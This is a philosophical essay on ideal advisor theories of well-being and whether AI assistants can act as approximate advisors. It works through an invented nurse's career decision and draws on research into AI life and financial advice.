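# AI assistants as approximate ideal advisors

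## What an ideal advisor is, and why an AI might serve as one

In moral philosophy, an ideal advisor is an imagined version of a person who knows all the relevant facts and makes no errors of reasoning. According to ideal advisor theories, what this imagined version would want for the actual person determines what is good for that person. "Good" here refers to how well the person's life goes for them, not how moral it is. No such advisor exists, but many people now describe their circumstances to an AI assistant and ask what they should do. The assistant draws on far more text than any of them will ever read. Could it do some of the ideal advisor's work while leaving people to make up their own minds?

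### From desire to advice

The theory grew out of a simpler one, which holds that something is good for a person if and only if that person desires it. The simpler theory is attractive because it doesn't require an independent account of goodness, which philosophers have repeatedly failed to produce. But people want things that harm them. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) gives the example of someone who wants a very strong drug without knowing its long-term effects.

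The obvious fix is to ask what the person would want if they knew about the drug. Shemmer traces how this condition leads to others. Knowing about the drug may not be enough, because a well-grounded desire seems to require knowing the alternatives too (though Shemmer has doubts about this step). The person must also be able to take the information in. Some facts can only be learned through experience. Someone choosing between two films can know all about both and still not know how either would affect them. The last condition is instrumental rationality, which means choosing the means that serve one's ends. The person whose desires count is now someone who has experienced every life open to them and understood all of it.

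A person's idealised self, the fully informed version of them, is a strange person to consult. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose idealised self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving complicated theorems. The idealised self would like a hard problem to work on, but we can infer very little from that about what the labourer needs in his own life.

In two papers of 1986, "Facts and Values" and "Moral Realism", the American philosopher Peter Railton got round this by changing the question. He set aside what the idealised self wants for itself and asked what it would want the actual person to want. A person's good, in the formula that Shemmer quotes, is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he knew everything about himself and his circumstances, grasped it vividly, and made no mistakes in his thinking or in choosing means to his ends. Stated as a condition:

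> X is good for a person if and only if that person's idealised self, considering the person's actual situation, would want the person to want X.

Philosophers call this the advice model. It concerns what the idealised person would want the actual person to want, which can differ from what the idealised person wants for their own life. The idealised mathematician may want to prove theorems and still, thinking about the labourer's evenings, want the labourer to want something else.

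Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels wretched and wants to settle his stomach with something familiar, a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which is hard to tell from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while clear fluids would help him quickly. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", a version of Lonnie who knows all this and also knows how unappealing Lonnie would find clear fluids. Lonnie-Plus would still want Lonnie to want them. So the clear fluids are good for Lonnie and the milk isn't, even though he wants it.

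Lonnie's case is persuasive, but it is easier than many real decisions because he already has the right goal, to feel better, and is wrong only about the means. One medical fact would correct his mistake, and he would probably agree once he heard it.

Railton was refining an older idea. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what they would desire if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to them. John Rawls took this up in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose after careful deliberation, knowing the relevant facts. Richard Brandt gave the idea a psychological form in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), where a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant information. Unlike these three, Railton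 has the informed person choose for someone who knows less rather than for themselves.

### A definition of a person's good, or a guide to it

The idea of Lonnie-Plus has two separate uses. It can define what is good for Lonnie as whatever Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want. It can also help Lonnie work out what to drink. The second use doesn't commit anyone to the first. Someone who thinks that well-being is pleasure, or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge, can reject Railton's theory and still find it sensible to ask "what would I want here if I knew more?"

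An AI can only be a guide to what is good for a person, and cannot define it. If an assistant had told Lonnie to drink the milk, the milk would still have made him ill, and the assistant would have been wrong. If its answers defined his good, they could not be wrong. An AI assistant is at best an approximate advisor, because its answers are evidence of what an ideal advisor would say but can be incomplete or mistaken.

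Giving up the definition of well-being is a smaller loss than one might expect, and it removes at least one difficulty. Shemmer points out that the advice model depends on the idealised self's goodwill. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that reflects John's goals, not his neighbour's good. Similarly, an idealised self who wanted leisure for himself and hard labour for his actual counterpart would only be revealing a perverse streak. Stipulating that the idealised self is benevolent would make the definition circular, because to be benevolent is to aim at someone's well-being, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

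A friend can give kind and useful advice without a theory of well-being, and a company can try to build an assistant that serves its users' interests without first defining an interest. But the company still needs some way to tell good advice from bad, and it can't consult a fully informed version of the user, like Lonnie-Plus, because that advisor is hypothetical.

A guide can also be useful while falling far short of full information, an idea whose coherence some philosophers dispute. Lonnie needed one fact.

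Dana's case, which is invented, is harder than his. She is a 41-year-old nurse deciding whether to leave a secure job for a two-year retraining course, and after a late shift she asks an AI assistant about it. Part of what she lacks is ordinary information, such as what the course costs in total, how many students finish it, what they earn afterwards, and whether her employer would take her back. The assistant may be able to supply some of this, or at least tell her where to look and what to ask.

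Some of what she doesn't know is about herself. She may be tired of nursing, or only of late shifts on one particular ward, and the two could feel much the same to her. If the problem is the ward, she is right that something is wrong, but the course might be the wrong remedy, like the glass of milk. A good question from the assistant could reveal which it is.

Part of Dana's difficulty is deciding how much security is worth giving up at 41 for work she might like better, and that isn't obviously a gap in her knowledge. Her idealised self would have a wish about this, but it is much less clear where an AI assistant would get one. That depends partly on how its makers produced it.

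### How developers make an assistant, and what the ratings measure

An AI assistant is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Each is built on a large language model, a neural network that its developers first train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. A model with only this training continues whatever text it receives. Given Dana's question, it might write another worried post, as if the question came from a careers forum, instead of answering it.

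Further training turns the model into something that answers, and people's ratings have a central place in it. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score, $r$, fitted so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

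$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a wider gap means a more confident prediction. The developers then adjust the language model over many rounds so that it produces answers with higher scores.

That formula doesn't include what happened to the person who asked. The reward model learns which answers raters prefer when they read them, but Dana's question is about how the next several years of her life will go.

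The gap between those two things depends a good deal on the raters. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language account of an investigation by the technology site 404 Media, reports that OpenAI is recruiting hundreds of paid contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, with the users' names removed, and to rate and criticise the replies. One reviewer put the pay at more than $50 an hour. According to instructions seen by 404 Media, OpenAI teaches reviewers to discourage excessive flattery, so it is evidently not just asking them which answer feels nicest. Other raters are AI models. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes training in which Claude produces two responses to an invented scenario and a separate copy of Claude grades them against its constitution, Anthropic's written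 account of how the model should behave.

A careful rater who knows something about careers will tend to favor answers that would help someone like Dana, so the training does carry information about good advice, though indirectly. The rater is a stranger to Dana, judges the answer the day it is given, and never learns whether she took the course. In contrast, Lonnie-Plus knows Lonnie completely and knows how drinking the milk would affect him.

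### How many people already ask

Questions like Dana's are common. Anthropic drew a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left roughly 639,000. About 6% of these were requests for personal guidance, and about a quarter of those requests concerned work and career.

The figure for ChatGPT is higher but less certain. About 15% of ChatGPT conversations are requests for life advice, according to an internal OpenAI document that an employee passed to *The New York Times*. Kashmir Hill drew on the document in "A.I. Is His Wingman", which the newspaper published on 29 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, stresses that OpenAI has not released these statistics. Nearly half of the requests are about conflicts with other people, according to Infobae's *Uno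 de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026), which also points out that the figures can't show how many different users ask for advice or whether they act on it.

The two figures use different definitions and units, so they don't show that ChatGPT's users seek guidance two and a half times as often as Claude's. Anthropic counted only people asking what they should do in their own lives, and left out requests for facts or general opinions. Neither Infobae nor Faisal reports how OpenAI defined "life advice". Anthropic also filtered for unique users, while the OpenAI figure is a share of conversations, in which one person who asks every night may count many times.

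Estimates of how often people ask AI about relationships depend heavily on what is counted. On ChatGPT, these questions make up nearly half of 15% of conversations, or about 7%. On Anthropic's figures, relationships make up 12% of guidance requests, or about 0.7% of the filtered Claude sample. WBUR (2025), a Boston public radio station, reported researchers' figure of 1.9% for relationship advice and talk of personal feelings on ChatGPT. The station called this a share of users, but the researchers had counted messages, and one conversation can contain many messages. Some of the spread may be real, because the products attract different people and habits change in a year. But a tenfold gap between roughly similar categories looks more like a difference in definitions and units than in behavior. The figures do support the modest claim that asking an AI for advice is common. ChatGPT has more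 than 900 million users, according to The Insider, so even a small share of their conversations involves a very large number of people asking what to do.

The same OpenAI document gives reasons to doubt that the assistant is a nearly ideal advisor. Infobae reports that the company's own model behaviour team found that ChatGPT began analysing before it had enough context and gave firm answers to questions nobody can answer, such as whether a partner will love the user again. An assistant often has only one side of the story, typed by someone upset, so it lacks the full information that an ideal advisor has by definition.

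### The case for an AI that only advises

Two objections to ideal advisor theories apply to Dana. The first, the misfit objection, is that what suits the idealised self may not suit the actual person, who has different abilities, habits and limits. An idealised Dana might flourish in work that the actual Dana would find miserable.

The alienation objection is that something can't be good for a person if it doesn't appeal to them, and what their idealised self wants for them might not. In an argument Shemmer summarises, the philosopher Connie Rosati imagines someone who learns what her fully informed self wants for her and replies that the informed person isn't really her.

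The proposal is that an AI which only advises escapes both objections, because the actual person still decides. Under the definition, if Dana's idealised self would want her to want the course, then the course is good for her, whatever she thinks of it. But when an assistant recommends evening study, she can answer that she has never managed to study after a late shift, and the assistant can change its advice or she can ignore it. If a recommendation doesn't appeal to her, she can turn it down, and nobody has declared it good for her over her protests.

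This is partly right, since giving Dana an advisor she can overrule is safer than letting a theory override her judgment or a system act for her. But the argument depends heavily on Dana's ability to judge the advice. To reject advice that doesn't fit, she has to notice that it doesn't fit, and she turned to the assistant because there were things about her situation that she couldn't see. Her refusal also wouldn't show that the advice was bad. Lonnie had no appetite for the clear fluids he needed, and if Lonnie-Plus had been a voice on his phone that he could overrule, he might well have ordered the milk.

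How much Dana relies on the assistant over time also matters. If she asks it one question this year, argues with the answer and talks it over with her sister, she is plainly making her own decision. If she has brought it every significant choice for five years and mostly done what it suggested, she still makes the final decision, but it is harder to say how much of the judging she does. The proposal's answer to both objections depends on her doing that judging herself.

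## Setting the standard the AI's advice should meet

To judge whether an assistant gave Dana good advice, we need to know what would have made the advice right. One answer is "what her idealised self would want for her", but philosophers have meant several things by this, and some versions are much harder for an advisor to meet than others.

### Three standards

The least demanding standard is informed choice. Advice meets it if it matches what Dana would choose if she knew the relevant facts. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives ordinary cases that make this standard attractive. A thirsty person stops wanting a drink on learning that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged loses the desire on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. In each case the later desire seems better, and the new information seems to have improved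 it. For Dana, the relevant facts are mostly about the course and her employer. The assistant has to find them, work out which ones matter to her, and tell her which ones it couldn't find.

Philosophers disagree about how much the person has to know. Sidgwick and Railton ask for perfect or full information, as Murphy (1999) points out, while Brandt asks only for established facts. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) quotes Brandt as limiting this information to what the science of the person's day accepts, plus publicly accessible evidence and the principles of logic. An AI assistant comes much closer to meeting Brandt's requirement than Railton's, though it knows only what Dana has typed about her ward.

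Corrected choice is more demanding, because it also removes errors of reasoning. Suppose Dana writes that she can't leave because she has already put eighteen years into nursing. This looks like the sunk-cost fallacy, which is letting time or effort you can't recover decide what you do next. But she may mean that she is good at nursing and that her colleagues rely on her, which are good reasons to stay. An assistant that corrects her without asking could mistake something she values for an error. Meeting this standard takes some skill in logic and more skill in finding out what she meant.

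The most ambitious standard, developed values, is what Dana would choose if further experience and reflection had also changed what she cares about. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar standard in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) for a far more powerful AI, which would be guided by what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

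For Dana, this means the assistant must predict her future values and then judge them. She cares about security now. In ten years she might care less about it because she has paid off more of her mortgage, or more because she has been ill. If an illness made her cautious, the assistant would have to decide whether she had learned something or become too fearful before it could count the change as development, and it couldn't settle that using facts about nursing courses.

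Advice that appeals to Dana's developed values is also hard to check. She can challenge advice that aims at informed choice by asking which fact she is missing, and advice that aims at corrected choice by asking where her reasoning went wrong. But someone who appeals to her developed values can always reply that she would agree if she had grown, and she can't test that today. An assistant talking to a near-stranger can reasonably aim at informed and corrected choice. It should raise developed values as a question, such as whether Dana expects to care this much about security in ten years, rather than use them as grounds for a recommendation.

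### Whether one mind could know enough

Even informed choice is hard to make sense of when the information has to be complete. In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), the philosopher David Sobel argued that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. An idealised Dana would somehow have to live all the lives open to the actual Dana and then compare them.

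Sobel considered two ways she might do it. She could live the lives one after another and remember each, but then she wouldn't experience the later ones as Dana would. *Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell 2006) gives the example of John F. Kennedy's assassination: someone who lived through 1963 in many successive lives would feel the news properly only the first time. Or she could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. She would then experience each life as it really is, but by the time she compared them, her outlook would be very different from the one she had in any of them. Remembering a religious life from that outlook may be quite unlike having lived it. Sobel added that the process might drive her mad.

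Rosati (1995) makes a related argument in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* about choices that change the person who makes them, such as those between a secular and a religious life, or between the arts and business. Norlin (1995), who reviewed the paper, contrasts these with choosing an ice cream. Picking licorice over peach doesn't give anyone new tastes, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to have. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to adapt so completely to each that it had no character of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks this shows that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to trouble, but not that one is impossible.

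Most of this does not apply to an AI assistant. The writer Gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument step by step in *Against utilitarianism* and finds that it depends on the premise that the judge of lives must never err. Without that premise the argument fails, because a judge that is allowed to be wrong can have incomplete information and sometimes contradict itself.

Two of Gwern's readers had an exchange that makes the difference clear. One objected that judging lives is easy: Alice spends her only day reading a good book, Bob spends his being beaten up by angry baboons, and Alice's life is better. The other answered with the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop, and nobody refutes him by pointing to one program that obviously stops. Both readers have a point. A definition of a person's good has to cover the hard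 pairs of lives as well as Alice and Bob. Dana's assistant only has to help her compare the two or three options she has, and it can say when it doesn't know. (Even for a definition the demand may be too strong. A third reader observed that a sensible definition of baldness leaves some heads undecided.)

Norlin similarly argues that Rosati's arguments count against full information but not against every theory that appeals to informed desires. They might not defeat a theory that required only everything a person is capable of knowing. Rosati describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available. Dana, typing after a late shift, isn't in those conditions. The simplest way for the assistant to bring her closer to them may be to suggest that she revisit the question after a day off.

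Loeb's objections, as Gwern summarises them, are more practical. Becoming fully informed would take lifetimes. Restricting the information to the science of the day would shorten the task, but it would also make a person's good depend on when they lived. That is a serious problem for a definition of a person's good, because what is good for Dana would change whenever researchers corrected a mistake. It isn't a problem for an advisor, because an assistant that follows the best evidence available in 2026 has given reasonable advice even if the evidence and the advice turn out to be wrong.

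Time is still short, because Dana has perhaps an hour to take in the information, even if the model was trained on thousands of accounts of people retraining. The assistant has to choose what to tell her, which already involves judging what matters to her.

Part of Sobel's worry also applies to the assistant, which has never been a nurse or a student and depends on what nurses and students have written. Someone who retrained and is glad of it judges the decision by tastes that the new job helped to form, while staying has shaped the tastes of someone who didn't retrain. Both can be sincere and well informed about their own lives. More accounts like these won't remove the difficulty, but the assistant can at least tell Dana whether each opinion came from someone who retrained or someone who stayed.

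With so much uncertainty, how should anyone compare the options? Campbell suggests doing it in pairs. His proposal concerns only how satisfying a life feels from the inside, and he designed it for an idealised judge, but the procedure is simple enough for Dana. An option earns two points for each pairing it wins and one for each pairing that is too close to call:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{wins} + \text{ties}$$

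Suppose Dana clearly prefers a day ward to her current late shifts but can't rank the retraining course against either. The day ward scores 3, the course 2 and the late shifts 1. Campbell expects a ranking like this to be "accurate, even if not perfectly precise", and an advisor hardly needs more precision than that.

But Dana's ranking depends on which options are on the list. If she crosses off the late shifts, the day ward and the course tie at one point each. The day ward led only because she had compared it with a job she wanted to leave. An assistant that draws up the list can therefore change the ranking without saying anything false about any option.

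### How the facts are presented

Velleman's objection to Brandt applies in full to a real advisor. Brandt's test of a desire, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy", relies on vivid exposure to the facts. Velleman replied that the same fact can be represented in many ways, and that each may affect a person's desires differently. A table of figures and a photograph can both be accurate and vivid. If Dana would want the course after seeing one but not the other, there is no single answer to what she would want after vividly representing the facts.

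An assistant faces this problem whenever it presents information. Suppose that 40% of students drop out of the course. The assistant can tell Dana that, or tell her that 60% finish, or describe one mother of two who left in the second year with debts. All three would be true, but they would probably leave her with quite different feelings about enrolling. Statistics alone aren't neutral either, because they may not convey what dropping out would be like.

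The order matters as well. Campbell imagines someone sampling thirty-one flavours of ice cream, and notes that they may rate a flavour lower after Mint Chocolate Chip than after Lima Bean Delight. It also matters whether people see their options together. In one experiment, people who saw only one of two second-hand dictionaries offered more if it was the one in perfect condition. People who saw both offered more for the other, which had a torn cover but twice as many entries. The number of entries meant little to people who had nothing to compare it with. An assistant may likewise get a different reaction if it describes the course on Monday and the day ward on Thursday than if it describes them together.

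More information won't solve this, since it would also have to come in some form and some order. The assistant can check how much the presentation matters by giving the drop-out rate both ways, describing the options again in the opposite order, and asking whether Dana's preference has changed. If her preference stays the same, the presentation probably wasn't responsible for it. If it changes, she has learned that it is unsteady, which is worth knowing before she gives up a secure job. But the assistant still can't look up which presentation was right.

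### When idealised selves disagree

All this assumes that there is one idealised Dana to approximate, but there may be several. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the facts about a person and the rules for idealising them don't single out one idealised version of that person.

Shemmer describes an idealised self who goes through a religious conversion that is not irrational, though nothing he has learned requires it. He wants his actual counterpart to convert too. Another version of the same person, with the same information, might never have converted and would not want this. If both are free of error, it is hard to see why either one's wishes should be decisive.

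The same facts can also lead one person to two different judgments. In Campbell's example, Jackie is happily married and doesn't know that her husband is having an affair with her sister. She sees a film about a woman in the same position and judges the woman's life pitiable. When she learns the truth about her own marriage, she doesn't judge her own life pitiable, because it also contains friendships and projects that she had undervalued. The facts about the affair don't settle whether her first judgment was cold and the second is more sensitive to her whole situation, or whether the second is a defence mechanism.

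Two idealised versions of Dana could know the same facts and weigh them differently. One might focus on how a serious illness at 55 would affect her and want her to keep her secure job. The other might focus on the prospect of twenty more years of work that bores her and want her to leave.

One view is that such options must be close in value, so it matters little which she picks. Campbell argues for something like this about experiences. An hour playing catch with one's son and a good Thai meal may seem impossible to compare, but if the meal gets steadily worse, with a hair in the dish and then a huffy waiter, at some point the game is clearly better. He concludes that both were always on one scale and were hard to compare only because they were close in value.

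If the course and the secure job were nearly tied for Dana, a clear improvement to one of them should decide it. Suppose she learns that graduates of the course earn $3,000 a year more than she thought, a sum she would certainly notice. If she is still exactly as torn, a near tie is a poor explanation for her indecision. She probably hasn't settled how to weigh security against interesting work.

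One remedy is to let the idealised selves vote. Nick Bostrom suggested a parliament for people who are unsure which moral theory is true, in which each theory has delegates who bargain and vote. To apply this to Dana, an AI would simulate many extrapolated versions of her, some starting from age 30 and others from 41, developing along different paths, and some of these versions would become the delegates. No delegate has to live more than one life, so the parliament avoids the need for forgetting and remembering. But no delegate knows all the other lives from experience, someone has to decide which versions get seats, and a vote can end in a tie. Even a clear majority for the course might include delegates who wanted it for incompatible reasons, which would give Dana no particular reason to accept the result.

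Another remedy is to let the actual Dana decide which of her idealised selves to trust with authority over her life, as she might appoint a trustee. The obvious objection is that this gives the final word to the person whose ignorance and confusion were the reason for idealising in the first place. Defenders reply that idealising has already removed the options she could favour only by mistake, so her preference among the rest can settle the question without reintroducing those mistakes.

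That is a good reply if Dana sees her idealised selves as they are. In practice, she sees at most a few sketches written by the assistant, and if it describes the adventurous one more appealingly, Velleman's problem returns. The trustee model suits an AI assistant better because nobody can hold the parliament: no existing system can extrapolate a person along hundreds of paths from a few paragraphs about her job. The assistant can still borrow from the parliament on a smaller scale, by presenting the best case that each of two or three plausible Danas would make, in similar detail, and then asking Dana which she finds most convincing.

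The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more sceptical. In "On the Limits of Idealized Values" (2021), he argues that there are many ways to idealise a person, that these may lead to different values, and that there may be nothing about the person that makes one of them the correct one. Asking which idealisation the person would endorse on reflection doesn't help much, because there are also many ways to reflect. Carlsmith still thinks it is worth finding out what various idealised selves would want, but he doubts that this can settle what to value. He thinks people have to decide that for themselves at some point.

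If Carlsmith is right, part of Dana's question has no answer for an assistant to approximate. A more capable assistant might tell her more about the course and about herself, but it couldn't tell her how much security she ought to give up, because there would be no fact about that. An assistant that confidently told her to take the course would be claiming to know something nobody could know.

His argument still leaves room for agreement on many points, however. Idealised Danas who disagree about security would presumably all want her to find out whether the course qualifies her for the job she has in mind, and not to resign during a week of bad shifts. This suggests a workable standard for the assistant. It should firmly recommend whatever almost any reasonable idealisation of Dana would want, and where they would disagree, it should tell her what they would disagree about.

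### A field where the right answer can be calculated

Personal finance shows what a more exact standard looks like. Economists have a theory of how people should save and invest over a lifetime, called life-cycle theory, and it is precise enough to compute. In its simplest form, a household chooses its spending $c_t$ at each age $t$ to maximise

$$E\left[\sum_t \beta^t p_t\, u(c_t)\right]$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of still being alive, $u$ measures how much good a given amount of spending does, $\beta$ measures patience, and $E$ is an average over possible incomes and investment returns. Because an extra $1,000 does more good in a lean year than in a rich one, the theory recommends moving money from good years to bad ones. Economists call this consumption smoothing.

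Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, used this theory to assess OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to an AI advisor: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and save, and one asking how to invest. After checks for AI-written and uninformative answers, 952 respondents remained. The researchers then simulated people who earn, lose jobs, invest and pay taxes from age 22 to 90, under conditions based on American data. At each age, they matched a simulated person with a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, inserted the simulated person's figures into the respondent's message, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model converted the written advice into amounts to save and invest, which the simulated person followed for that year.

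The advice was good on the broad questions. Following it would have brought most respondents' actual behavior closer to the theory. Virtually all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. Nearly all held stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and held a smaller share in stocks after 45. The model also raised topics that people hadn't asked about. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), 6% of respondents mentioned liquidity, meaning money they could get at quickly, but it appeared in 83% of the replies.

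The theory was also exact enough to show where the advice went wrong. Choukhmane and colleagues found that the model relied on round numbers and rules of thumb, and let portfolios drift with the market when it should have rebalanced them. Under its advice, people who lost their jobs would cut spending sharply even when they had enough cash to get by, and retired people would spend too little. A more detailed message that mentioned life-cycle planning reduced the reliance on rules of thumb and improved the smoothing of spending, but did not improve the rebalancing. The main results were similar with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

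The quality of the question also mattered. Messages from people with low financial literacy led to nearly $50,000 (about 4%) less wealth at age 60 than messages from people with high literacy. MIT Sloan reports that messages from women led to less wealth than messages from men by a similar percentage. When the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical messages, the model recommended more stocks for men. This accounted for about a third of the difference between men and women in the recommended share of diversified stock funds, and the rest came from differences in what they wrote.

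Nobody followed the advice in real life, so the study measures the advice and not its effect on people. Advice that leads to more wealth is also not necessarily better. In the theory, money is only useful for spending, so someone who dies with a fortune after a frugal retirement has planned badly. If women on average prefer less risk, a lower share of stocks might even suit many of them, though one word would be the model's only evidence of that preference.

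The theory calculates the best plan for a given level of patience and attitude to risk, but it doesn't determine how patient anyone should be. The advice implied unusually high patience, which may or may not match what the respondents wanted. So even in finance, someone has to settle what the person values before the calculation can begin. Economists can do that with a few numbers because the choices they study all come down to money spent at different times.

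Dana has to weigh security against interesting work. Someone could assign a number to each and compute an answer, but the answer would depend almost entirely on the numbers they chose. Retraining might also change how much she cares about each, as Rosati's argument suggests, whereas the standard model assumes a person's preferences stay fixed for life. Decades of records show how stocks have performed, but no comparable record shows how people like Dana feel ten years after leaving nursing, or how they would have felt if they had stayed. Questions about relationships are harder still, because the outcome also depends on what a second person wants and does.

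An assistant should still get the arithmetic in Dana's decision right. Suppose the course costs $20,000, she gives up $100,000 in take-home pay over the two years, and the new job pays $12,000 a year more after tax. She would need ten years in the new job to recover the $120,000, and would be 53 by then. That may change her mind if she had assumed it would take three years, but it is no reason to stay in her current job if she would gladly pay that much for work she likes.

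## Fitting the advice to the person as they are

That arithmetic only holds if Dana finishes the course. Her idealised self surely would, because she knows what the exams require, reasons without mistakes and doesn't give up after one bad assignment. But suppose the actual Dana dropped out of two evening courses in her thirties. Advice that could give her idealised self a new career could leave her with debts and no qualification.

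### The misfit objection

The misfit objection is that an idealised self makes a poor guide, because whatever makes her ideal also changes what suits her. Her tastes may differ, as with Shemmer's labourer, whose idealised self wants hard theorems to prove. She may have a calmer temper, abilities the actual person lacks, or no use for things the actual person badly needs. A fully informed Dana wouldn't phone the college to ask how many students finish, since she already knows. If the actual Dana followed her example, she would never find out.

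Philosophers call this last mistake the conditional fallacy. As Tubert (2016) explains in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, people sometimes have a reason to look for information or to become more rational, but someone already fully informed and rational has no such reason. A theory based only on what people would do if they were fully informed and rational therefore misses every reason they have because they are not.

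### Copying the idealised self or taking its advice

In *Internal Reasons*, a paper about reasons for action rather than well-being, the philosopher Michael Smith (1995) distinguished two ways of consulting an idealised self. On the example model, people should do what their idealised self would do in their place. On the advice model, which Railton's Lonnie-Plus illustrates, they should do what their idealised self would want them to do.

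Smith adapts an example from the philosopher Gary Watson, in which a squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat and is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walked over, she would lose control and hit her opponent. The rational version knows this, and so would want her to leave the court and calm down. Lee Overton, who reviewed Smith's paper in 1996, thought it foolish to ask what you would do if you were your better self, and wiser to ask what your better self would do if he were you.

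Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, argues that the example model can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms. One way to try is to put the rational player in exactly the actual player's circumstances, including the anger, and ask what she would do. Tubert objects to a similar suggestion, arguing that it makes little sense to ask what a sound reasoner would do while not reasoning soundly. The advice model avoids this problem because it involves two people, one who reasons well and one who is furious.

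An advisor has to decide which facts about a person to accept. They should work around the squash player's temper, at least for the next ten minutes, but they shouldn't go along with everything a person wants. Tubert separates desires that depend on other desires from basic desires, which don't. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink from a glass of petrol that he thinks is gin. He wants this only because he wants a gin and tonic, so his advisor can reject the wish for the glass and keep the wish for the drink. Tubert treats a person's basic desires and abilities as circumstances that advice has to fit.

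Dana may want to take the course because she wants to get away from late shifts. If moving to the day ward would also achieve that, the assistant can question the course. But if she has simply always wanted to do the new job, her wish doesn't rest on a further reason that the assistant could correct. Dana may not know which is true, so the assistant could ask whether she would still want the course if she could start on the day ward tomorrow.

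Advice also has to be something the person can do. Following Williams, Tubert thinks that "I cannot" is enough to rule out a piece of advice. She points out that nobody would advise a friend to get to work on time by opening her wings and flying.

The advice model answers much of the misfit objection. The fully informed Dana can want the actual Dana to phone the college, even though she has no need to phone it herself. But this works because the imagined advisor already knows the actual person's tastes, temper and gaps in knowledge. An AI assistant has to find these out, and if it gets them wrong, its advice won't suit the person it is advising.

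### Whether to assume that the person will follow through

Unlike the squash player, who can't control herself, Dana is able to finish the course but might not. Should an advisor recommend the best thing she could do, or allow for what she would probably do?

Moral philosophers discuss this question using the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to a 1978 essay by Holly M. Smith, who then published as Holly Goldman. In the encyclopedia's version, a graduate student wants the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will ask someone else, get mediocre comments and receive a second-rate offer. If she agrees and never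 writes it, the student will get no offer at all. She could agree and write the review, but if she agreed, she would in fact put it off and never write it.

Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of actions she could take. Actualists think she should decline, because things would actually go better if she declined than if she agreed.

Possibilism can require someone to take the first step towards the worst outcome, which becomes harder to accept as the stakes rise. Actualism seems to excuse people too easily, since the professor escapes a duty only because she is unreliable.

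Actualism looks more plausible when the person's own interests are at stake, as Dana's are. The philosopher Christopher Woodard imagines someone who would be better off taking a trip but is so afraid of flying that, if she bought a ticket, she would not board the plane. It is hard to believe that she should buy the ticket anyway, though some possibilists think she should because boarding is within her control.

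Even possibilists can accept that an advisor should allow for a person's failings. If a friend of the professor knows that she won't write the review, the best the friend can do is tell her to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, accepts this and concludes that good advice is sometimes false. He compares it to advising a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right. Timmerman and Yishai Cohen defend a hybrid view, with a separate practical "ought" that takes a person's shortcomings into account. In this practical sense, a person sometimes ought to do something wrong now to keep herself from doing something worse later.

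An assistant following Feldman would have to tell Dana something false for her own good. It can avoid this by making its advice conditional. Both sides could tell the professor, "Decline, unless you set aside Thursday to write it." Possibilists already say something close to this when they distinguish what a person ought to do without qualification from what she ought to do given that she won't do the best thing.

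The debate also assumes a definite fact about what the professor would do if she agreed, but Dana's assistant has at most an estimate.

### Dana's chances in numbers

Suppose that finishing the course would be worth 10 to Dana, dropping out 0, and staying in her job 5. The numbers are invented and stand for everything she cares about in each outcome, not only money. If $p$ is her chance of finishing, enrolling is worth

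$$10 \times p + 0 \times (1 - p) = 10p$$

Even if 60% of students finish, Dana's chance may be lower because she has dropped two courses before and plans to work agency shifts during term to pay the mortgage. If her chance is 40%, enrolling is worth 4 and staying is better. The two are equal at 50%. Suppose she raises her chance to 70% by limiting the agency shifts to the holidays and studying with another student on fixed days. Enrolling is then worth 7, and staying is better only if the lost income and inconvenience from this arrangement outweigh 2.

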